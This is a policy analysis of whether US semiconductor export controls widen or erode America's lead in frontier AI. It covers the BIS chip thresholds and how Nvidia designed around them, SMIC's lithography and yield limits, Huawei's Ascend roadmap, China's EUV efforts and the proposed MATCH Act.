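# Whether semiconductor export controls widen or erode the US lead in frontier AI over time

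## What the controls restrict and what counts as a lead

Export controls are rules that forbid companies to ship certain goods abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from getting advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the specialised memory that the chips need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Supporters expect the controls to keep American developers ahead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Critics expect them to push China to build its own chip industry, so that American firms lose a large market and the United States eventually loses its lead.

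Both camps are arguing about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Almost all of it comes from one kind of chip, which very few companies can make.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design and sell most of the AI chips on the open market, and Google designs its own. Their engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors using software mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, also American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm that does much of its work in the United States. Nvidia, AMD and Google own no factories that can make these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For leading AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

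TSMC builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the disc with light, and other machines etch the pattern, deposit new material and inspect the result. Finer patterns allow denser transistors, which do more arithmetic per watt and per square millimetre. Engineers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. It also leads in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. For the other steps, a foundry depends on Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and on Tokyo Electron in Japan.

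The finished processor can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's HBM, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. Joining processor and memory in one unit is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging, which TSMC also dominates. Finally, most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a large project off it takes months of engineering.

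China has companies at each of these steps. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, SMIC is the leading Chinese foundry, and CXMT is the leading Chinese memory maker. All three are still some way behind the foreign leaders and have relied on foreign machines.

Most of this chain lies outside the United States, but US law covers much of it. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US export law if its maker used American software or tools, as every advanced foundry does. The US government can therefore stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei.

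### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Before October 2022, the United States mostly restricted sales to named companies, or sales where the exporter knew of a forbidden military use. BIS argued in its new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that this no longer worked, because China was deliberately merging civilian and military research and exporters could seldom tell where a product would end up. So BIS began to control whole classes of goods by their technical performance.

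One half of the package required a licence for powerful AI chips and for goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and the other targeted China's ability to make advanced chips at home. BIS's press release of that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), listed the thresholds at which a factory in China fell under the rule: processors with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned factories at those levels faced a "presumption of denial", which in practice means a refusal, while foreign-owned factories in China got a case-by-case review. Americans also needed a licence to support work at such factories.

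The BIS rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. First, the trillions of operations per second its maker advertised, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to come to at least 4,800. BIS gave the examples of 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits, both of which meet the threshold. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A fast link was a reasonable sign that a chip was meant for training large models, because that work is split across thousands of processors that constantly exchange results.

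The rule was also easy to engineer around. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for an arithmetic score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, left the arithmetic unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It also slowed the link on the newer H100, which made the Chinese version, the H800, legal even though its arithmetic score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

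BIS closed that loophole in October 2023. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the revised rule dropped link speed and kept the threshold for arithmetic performance, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that without this test, a company could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. For example, a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres could be split into two chips of 3,000 each, both below the 4,800 threshold. But each half would still have a density of 7.5, and the rule restricted any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second, lower tier of limits covered weaker chips.

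Under the 2023 package, a firm headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent also needed a licence to receive controlled chips anywhere in the world, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. BIS also extended the chip controls to dozens of other countries because of reports that goods were passing through them to China.

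These gaps gave Chinese buyers more time to purchase chips, about a year in the case of the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that companies had also asked for longer notice before such rules take effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key manufacturing tools and stockpile components.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for large, less dense chips, and its density of about 2.9 is below a separate limit of 3.2. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100, but its memory is faster, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 chip thresholds counted memory speed. Memory speed matters most when a finished model is answering users, because the processor then spends much of its time waiting for data.

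BIS made its next large revision in December 2024, changing the controls on advanced computing items, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. It added controls on HBM, including stacks that South Korean firms make with American technology, and restricted more chipmaking tools. Until then, Chinese designers who could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips could still buy the foreign memory they needed to build substitutes.

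A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for trusted destinations, and for the first time controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. Officials were worried about chips leaking to China through third countries and about large clusters being built in places with weak security. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The same firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned companies that day that using Huawei's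 Ascend chips risked breaking American law.

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still applied, because the rule had absorbed that requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance BIS issued a year later, which confirmed that it did.

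Meanwhile, the US government had twice changed its policy on the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, targeting memory and link speeds that the written thresholds did not cover. In July, while Beijing was using its limits on rare earth exports as pressure in trade talks, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the H20 sales, but Beijing soon discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.

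The formal rule followed in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Memory speed was now a written limit, though a high one, and the TPP ceiling was more than four times the old threshold. To qualify, the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Total shipments of a given product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The easier review applied only to chips going from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faced a presumption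 of denial.

| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
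| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025; licences again from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

All of these rules covered the movement of hardware, but not renting access to it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS held that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips that it could not lawfully import, as long as they were in a data center abroad. BIS asked for comments on this risk in October 2023 and issued an interim final rule three years later. BIS (2026) said the rule would bring protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

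That rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Linked data centers count together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several sites. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers there. It finally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

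Morrison Foerster describes the whole sequence of controls as a steady expansion "in fits and starts". That is true of the range of goods and activities that need a licence, but the limit on the strength of the chips that China may buy has both fallen and risen. The strongest chip allowed was the H800 in mid-2023 and the much weaker H20 in 2024. The limit was lower still for some months of 2025, then rose to the H200 in 2026. Anyone assessing the controls' effects therefore has to specify which year's controls they mean.

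### What the government said it wanted

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, gave a speech that both sides of the debate still quote (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said that approach was out of date and that, for foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

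Under a sliding scale, the technology a rival may buy improves as the American frontier advances, so the gap stays about the same. The 4,800 threshold was fixed, so as Nvidia's products improved every year, the gap between the best American chips and the chips China was allowed to buy widened without anyone tightening the rule.

BIS described a narrower aim. In 2022 it wrote that it intended to limit China's access to chips and its development of AI for uses such as military modernisation, nuclear weapons design and the surveillance of citizens. This aim does not commit the agency to keeping American chatbots a certain number of months ahead of Chinese ones. A control could slow Chinese weapons research and have little effect on the commercial race, or the reverse. This report uses the lead in frontier AI as its measure because Sullivan's speech and most of the later debate did.

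By January 2026 the official standard had changed again. The preamble in the Federal Register still refers to maintaining American technological superiority, but the conditions on H200 sales are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Staying ahead is a much weaker goal than staying as far ahead as possible. Selling China the H200, which was a generation behind the Blackwell chips Nvidia was then selling at home, also looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had set aside.

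### Four ways to measure a lead

People who disagree about whether the lead is growing are often measuring different things.

Per-chip performance compares the best processor each country can make or buy. The thresholds apply directly to this measure, and it is the easiest to look up. It can mislead on its own because a developer with weaker chips can use more of them, though that takes more electricity, networking and engineering effort.

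Yearly chip output is the number of chips a country's firms produce in a year multiplied by the performance of each. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the rated arithmetic speed of one H100. Output depends on tools, memory and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work), so a country may design a capable chip and still make very few.

Installed compute is the stock of AI chips that a country's firms have in use at a given time, including legal and smuggled imports. It changes slowly because chips stay useful for years. A Chinese company that bought H800s in 2023, for example, still had them after the rule changed. A developer can also train a model on ten thousand chips that it rents in another country and does not own. Any ratio of American to Chinese compute therefore needs to be labeled as production, ownership or access.

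Capability lag is the number of months a Chinese model takes to match the best American model's measured performance. It is the measure closest to what most people mean by a lead in AI, but the controls affect it least directly. Better algorithms and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) can both shorten the lag while the compute gap grows.

Even with a single measure, expressing the lead as a ratio rather than a span of time can reverse the conclusion about whether it is growing or shrinking. In the invented example below, the follower has exactly the installed compute that the leader had two years earlier.

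| Year | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Ratio | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 to 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 48 | 4 | 12 to 1 | 2 |

(The leader had 1 unit in year 1 and 2 units in year 2.) The ratio triples in two years. The same figures could support a report that the follower is collapsing or one that it is keeping pace, because the leader's growth is speeding up. If growth is steady, the lag in years equals the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of the leader's yearly growth factor. A tenfold gap is then a lag of about 2.1 years if the leader triples its compute every year, and about 3.3 years if it only doubles it. Estimating the lead time therefore requires the growth rate as well as the ratio, and then some account of how much model capability the extra compute adds.

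### Compared with what

A control can add to the US lead even if the lead shrinks while the control is in force. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese models trailed American ones by twelve months when a control began, and that three years later they trail by eight. If Chinese developers with free access to Nvidia's best chips would by then have trailed by only three months, the control added five months to the lead. Similarly, a growing lead doesn't prove that the control helped, since the lead might have grown faster if American chip firms had kept their Chinese revenue and spent it on research.

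The effect of the controls at any date is the actual US lead minus the lead that would have existed without them, which nobody can observe. Comparing the lead before and after the controls does not isolate their effect, because American companies also multiplied their spending on data centers, and Beijing had already been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022.

The argument that the controls erode the lead is a claim about what would have happened without them, and critics have made it since the rules began. In the public comments that BIS answered in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American goods. Other commenters feared that foreign manufacturers would design American parts out of their products. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage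 and would keep the rules as focused as it could. Its reply contains no estimate of how large the effect might be.

Such an estimate has to compare the policy with a specific alternative, such as a world with no controls, or one in which the 2023 thresholds stayed in force and nobody sold China an H200. A policy can look good against the first and poor against the second. Either comparison requires estimating what Chinese laboratories would have bought, what Huawei and SMIC would have built with fewer captive customers, and what Nvidia would have done with the revenue. Chipmaking tools are the natural place to start because they limit how good a chip China can make when it cannot buy one.

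## Chipmaking tools and how good a chip China can make

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019, so this limit predates the October 2022 rules and would probably have held without them. The 2022 rules cut Chinese factories off from new American tools and from the American engineers who maintained the old ones. In 2023 the Dutch government also began restricting some of ASML's DUV machines. SMIC has to make China's AI chips with the DUV machines it already owns or can still buy.

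### Printing a 7-nanometre chip without EUV

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a line it can print. The standard formula for the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ NA

where NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines work at 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35. Engineers call them immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the silicon. The formula gives a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, so lines can repeat every 70 nanometres or so at best, and factories manage a little under 80. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

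Node names no longer match any measurement on the chip. On a 7 nm-class chip the finest wires repeat about every 40 nanometres, and on a 5 nm-class chip about every 28. A foundry with only DUV machines can still reach 40 nanometres by multipatterning, which means building up one layer in several passes. It can print every second line and then the lines in between. Or it can print a coarse set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and etch away the originals, which leaves two fine lines for each coarse one. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2018. To make 5 nm chips with DUV machines, a foundry has to divide the line spacing by four instead of two, then run further passes to cut the lines to length.

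Each multipatterning pass needs its own coating, exposure, etching and cleaning, and has to line up with the earlier passes to within a few nanometres. The extra exposures also take up time on the lithography machines, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported that multipatterning probably lowers both yield and efficiency on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, and makes it hard for Chinese AI chips to match American ones on cost.

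SMIC could push DUV further, as there is no particular node at which physics rules out progress, but cost and risk would rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has published the most detailed public analysis of Huawei's plans, expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade, a level TSMC reached in 2020.

Transistor density gives a fairer comparison than node names. The table follows Epoch AI's figures, in millions of transistors per square millimetre.

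| Year | SMIC | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N+3: 113 | N3P (3 nm class): 224 |
| 2028 | N+4: about 137 | A16 (1.6 nm class): about 250 |
| 2029 | N+4, with N+5 to follow by about 2031 | A14 (1.4 nm class) |

TSMC's lead stays at roughly a factor of two throughout. SMIC does improve, but only by about 20% from N+3 to N+4.

### Defects and the size of a die

A foundry cuts each finished wafer into dies, the rectangles of silicon that become chips. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins the die it lands on, then

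yield = exp(−area × defect density)

SMIC does not publish its yields, so Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip, work. Each die is 137 square millimetres. If yield equals exp(−defect density × die area), then since exp(−0.357) is 0.70, the defect density is 0.357 ÷ 137, or about 0.0026 per square millimetre (one defect per 384 square millimetres). This implies the following yields for larger dies.

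| Die area (mm²) | Average defects per die | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0.36 | 70% |
| 400 | 1.04 | 35% |
| 665 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 800 | 2.08 | 12% |

Nvidia's largest dies are around 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one piece. A manufacturing process good enough for phone chips would leave seven out of eight of these dies unusable.

This probably explains Huawei's odd choice to use smaller dies in its current AI chip, the Ascend 950. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, joined two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC had reportedly made many of those dies. For the Ascend 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, and it cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in the example, this raises the share of each wafer that ends up in working dies from 18% to 35%.

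Huawei lost performance by doing this, because each chip now contains 40% less logic silicon. Epoch AI's production totals for 2026 imply that it counts a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5. The two ratings use different number formats, so the comparison is rough, but the newer chip appears slower at raw arithmetic. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures, but at that time Huawei's best chip still relied heavily on dies from Taiwan.

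The formula somewhat overstates the waste, because designers can often switch off the damaged part of an AI chip and sell the rest. SMIC can also lower its defect density. Halving it would raise the yield of an 800 mm² die from 12% to 35%, the same gain as halving the die's area. Foundries lower their defect rates largely through practice, which no export rule forbids, though the American controls cover many of the inspection machines that help engineers find the defects.

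### How far the Ascend 950 trails Nvidia

At 8-bit precision, a common format for AI work, the Ascend 950 runs at about 1 petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations per second. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, runs at almost 2. Nvidia's B300, on sale since 2025, is better compared at 4 bits, where Epoch AI puts it at 13.5 petaflops and the Ascend at 2, a gap of about 7×. The gap is nearer 4.5× at 8 bits, because Nvidia built the B300 to be especially fast at 4 bits.

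Die area accounts for about a factor of two in the performance gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950, because the B300 has two full-size dies and the Ascend 950 two half-size ones. The B300's denser transistors, higher power, clock speed and arithmetic unit design are responsible for the rest. So a large part of the gap comes from SMIC's tools, directly through density or indirectly through yield.

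| Chip | Shipping | 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | late 2027 | about 4 | not stated here |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | late 2028 | about 8 | 14.4 |

(The 950DT is the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. The arithmetic figures for the 960 and 970 follow from Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation.)

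Epoch AI expects the performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips to reach about 17.5× in 2027, based on 35 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 for Huawei's Ascend 950. That comparison falls close to the worst point in the product cycle for Huawei. The gap would shrink to about 9× once the Ascend 960 arrives, unless Nvidia has released a faster chip by then.

The lag in years is steadier than the ratio, as in the invented example earlier. The Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. For the Ascend 950, that estimate is a compromise between arithmetic speed and memory speed. The chip is still slower at arithmetic than a product from 2022, but its memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

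China's lag in manufacturing is longer than its lag in chips. Fortune (2026) put TSMC about five years ahead of what Huawei and SMIC can make together. Nvidia stayed on a refined 5 nm-class process through the B300 instead of using TSMC's newest. This helped Huawei's relative position until Nvidia moved to 3 nm with Rubin.

The gap is also narrower when the chips are compared by price. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000 and the B300 for $40,000. At those prices the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips are level on memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a finished model is answering users. The 950DT price is a guess, though, and Huawei's customers get a smaller share of the rated speed because its software is less mature.

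### Bigger packages, bigger systems and stacked logic

Huawei wants to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970. The N+4 manufacturing process will provide a factor of about 1.2, so the remaining factor of more than 3 has to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI expects most of it to come from packaging, by using larger dies or placing more of them side by side in one unit.

Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. Putting more dies in a package avoids that problem but makes assembly riskier, because one bad joint can ruin the whole package. To illustrate with invented success rates, if a package has ten parts and each is attached correctly 99% of the time, 90% of packages work. At 97% per part, only 74% do, and every failure wastes good silicon and scarce memory. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, and plans to go from 5.5 times the area of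 the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so Nvidia can also put more dies in each package, using denser silicon.

A package with three times the silicon makes a stronger chip, which is useful in itself, but it also uses three times the wafer area, so SMIC gets no more computing power out of each wafer.

**Joining thousands of chips.** Huawei is most competitive in large systems, where it connects far more processors through its fastest network than Nvidia does.

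| System | Chips on the fastest network | Link speed per chip, one way (TB/s) | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

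On paper, 8,192 Ascend 950s equal about 1,200 B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But the link speeds in the table are not directly comparable. Inside an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at once. Huawei achieved the same for 384 chips but cannot do so for 8,192, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024, and eight pods to a SuperPoD. The 1.0 terabyte per second in the table is the speed at which a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip then crosses shared links, where it may have to queue.

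How much this matters depends on the workload. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. Engineers can spread those sub-networks over thousands of chips and exchange mostly short messages, a pattern that suits the SuperPoD. Other workloads would repeatedly congest the shared links. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to settle this, such as how much data can flow between two halves of the system at once.

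Companies with stronger chips also build large systems. Google, for example, links 9,216 of its own AI processors in one pod. But Huawei's approach uses more electricity, optical parts and floor space for a given amount of work, and it has more components that can fail. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks.

Huawei's long-term answer to the limit on transistor density is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and bonds one on top of the other. The transistors stay in the 5 to 7 nm class, but nearly twice as many can fit in the same footprint. Signals can also travel a short distance between layers instead of along a wire across the chip, which saves time and power.

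Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. It reports that partial folding raised the density of its 2026 Kirin chip from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, cut power by 41% and raised the top clock speed by 13%. The power and speed gains do not occur together, since Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed and voltage, and the speed gain at full voltage. It plans to reach a density of 292 million by 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it calls equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers at today's 155 million each could hold at most 310 million, so the 2031 target needs a third layer, a denser layout or both.

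According to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*, the first AI chip on this path is the Ascend 990, around 2030. Stacking is much easier for a phone chip, which gives off perhaps 10 watts, than for an AI chip, which gives off hundreds, because the heat from one layer has to escape through or around another. Stacking also lowers yield, since a two-layer stack works only if both dies do. At the defect density used above, about half of Kirin-sized stacks would work (0.70 × 0.70), as would 12% of stacks with 400 mm² dies and between 1 and 2% of stacks with 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid much of this loss, though half of a folded circuit is hard to test by itself.

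Huawei's rivals can stack chips too. Caixin Global (2026) compares Huawei's LogicFolding to a TSMC technique that has been in mass production since 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation to stack two or more 1.6 nm-class layers in 2028, reaching a combined density above 500 million transistors per mm², when the newest Ascend will have a single layer at 137 million. For about two years, stacking would widen the density gap from 2× to nearly 4×. If Huawei meets its 2031 target, it will match the density of a single-layer 1.4 nm chip, but with worse power efficiency, yield and cost.

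### What could raise the ceiling

Chinese factories hold a large stock of foreign machines. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools, and blamed weak sanctions and enforcement for SMIC's continued expansion. More DUV machines let SMIC run more wafers and absorb the extra passes that multipatterning requires. They also give its engineers more practice, which lowers defect rates. But having more of these machines doesn't let SMIC print finer lines, so the stock increases the number of chips China can make more than it improves the quality of its best chip.

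Chinese toolmakers are far behind in lithography but stronger in etching and deposition. Their etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, although the machines may work more slowly and their makers could not quickly replace a whole fleet of foreign ones. Huawei has set up its own toolmaking business, SiCarrier, The Decoder reported. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV lithography machines for limited commercial use. A few days later James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put the planned output at five machines a year, against about 130 at ASML. Even a perfect copy of an ASML immersion machine would leave SMIC with the same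 193-nanometre light, so it would protect Chinese factories against tighter controls without moving them to a better node.

Only EUV would do that. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine (carried by Daily Sabah as *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips*, 2025). Former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and uses parts from older ASML systems. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip (TrendForce, 2025). The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

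The hardest part may be the optics. EUV machines focus light with mirrors, and the German firm Carl Zeiss supplies ASML's. China has struggled to match their precision, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. News from 2026 suggests that work has continued steadily without a breakthrough. James found in August that the prototype had still produced no chips. A Chinese start-up has since shown an EUV light source with 90% domestic parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its output is 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's production machines. A weaker source requires longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers per hour.

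ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers began volume production with its machines only around 2019. China should be quicker, since it is copying a proven design and has hired people who built it. But even if its machine produces a first working chip in 2028 or 2030, SMIC would still need years to improve reliability and yield before it could make large AI chips with EUV in quantity. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made advanced lithography to arrive after 2030. Chinese EUV machines could therefore matter a great deal to the AI contest in the 2030s while having almost no effect on the Ascend chips on Huawei's present roadmap.

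The tools for LogicFolding are much easier to get. The method depends on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two pieces of silicon directly, without solder. Epoch AI checked the main steps against the export rules and found most of them uncontrolled. EV Group of Austria can sell China machines that bond whole wafers, and Besi of the Netherlands can sell machines that place single dies. The controls do cover some of the tools for making vertical connections through the silicon, and a stack of three or more layers needs more of these connections. The controls therefore leave China fairly free to stack two layers but restrict it more beyond that.

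Chinese companies seem to be buying more of Besi's packaging machines. Buyers in China provided roughly 27% of the company's revenue in the first six months of 2025, and by the last quarter of that year they provided 45%. Some of those machines surely went to memory and other products, so the figures are a weak guide to Huawei's progress. China also has long experience in packaging, and its flash-memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, although memory chips run cooler than logic chips and tolerate more defects.

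### Gaps between allies and the MATCH Act

American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but according to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even when they could no longer sell the same machine. Many restrictions also depend on who is buying. Senator Andy Kim's office says Chinese firms exploit these "entity-based gaps" by ordering through front companies and subsidiaries.

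Kim is a sponsor of the MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in April 2026 to close both kinds of gap. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work in stages:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments would list the critical machines and the Chinese factories of concern. They would also press allies to refuse licences for those machines anywhere in China, and for sales and servicing at the listed factories.
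- After 150 days, Commerce would have to impose American controls on the equipment of any ally that had not adopted equivalent ones. The bill would let it claim authority over a foreign machine with any American content above zero.
- The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps.

The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. It would bar sales of the listed machines to every other buyer in the country, which would make front companies less useful. Baumgartner's office says in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* that the House version covers immersion DUV machines for advanced and older chips, and names SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, YMTC and the foundry Hua Hong. Tom's Hardware reported that a later amendment narrowed the limits on one kind of etching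 tool but left the DUV ban intact.

Experts disagree about how much a ban on servicing would hurt. The machines need constant calibration and new parts, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' factories. Some specialists told ChinaTalk that the tools could stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself is more cautious, because most of those engineers are Chinese, hired locally, and could go to work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to get. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or Gigaphoton in Japan, and the bill doesn't make clear whether they could keep supplying them. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply them instead. But if the ASML machines did fail, China has far too few of its own to replace them, and ChinaTalk thinks that could halt the country's advanced chipmaking for some years.

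The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has money at stake, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. That is most plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms already have machines to sell. In lithography, Chinese firms have had a strong incentive to build their own tools for years, yet they still plan to make only five machines a year.

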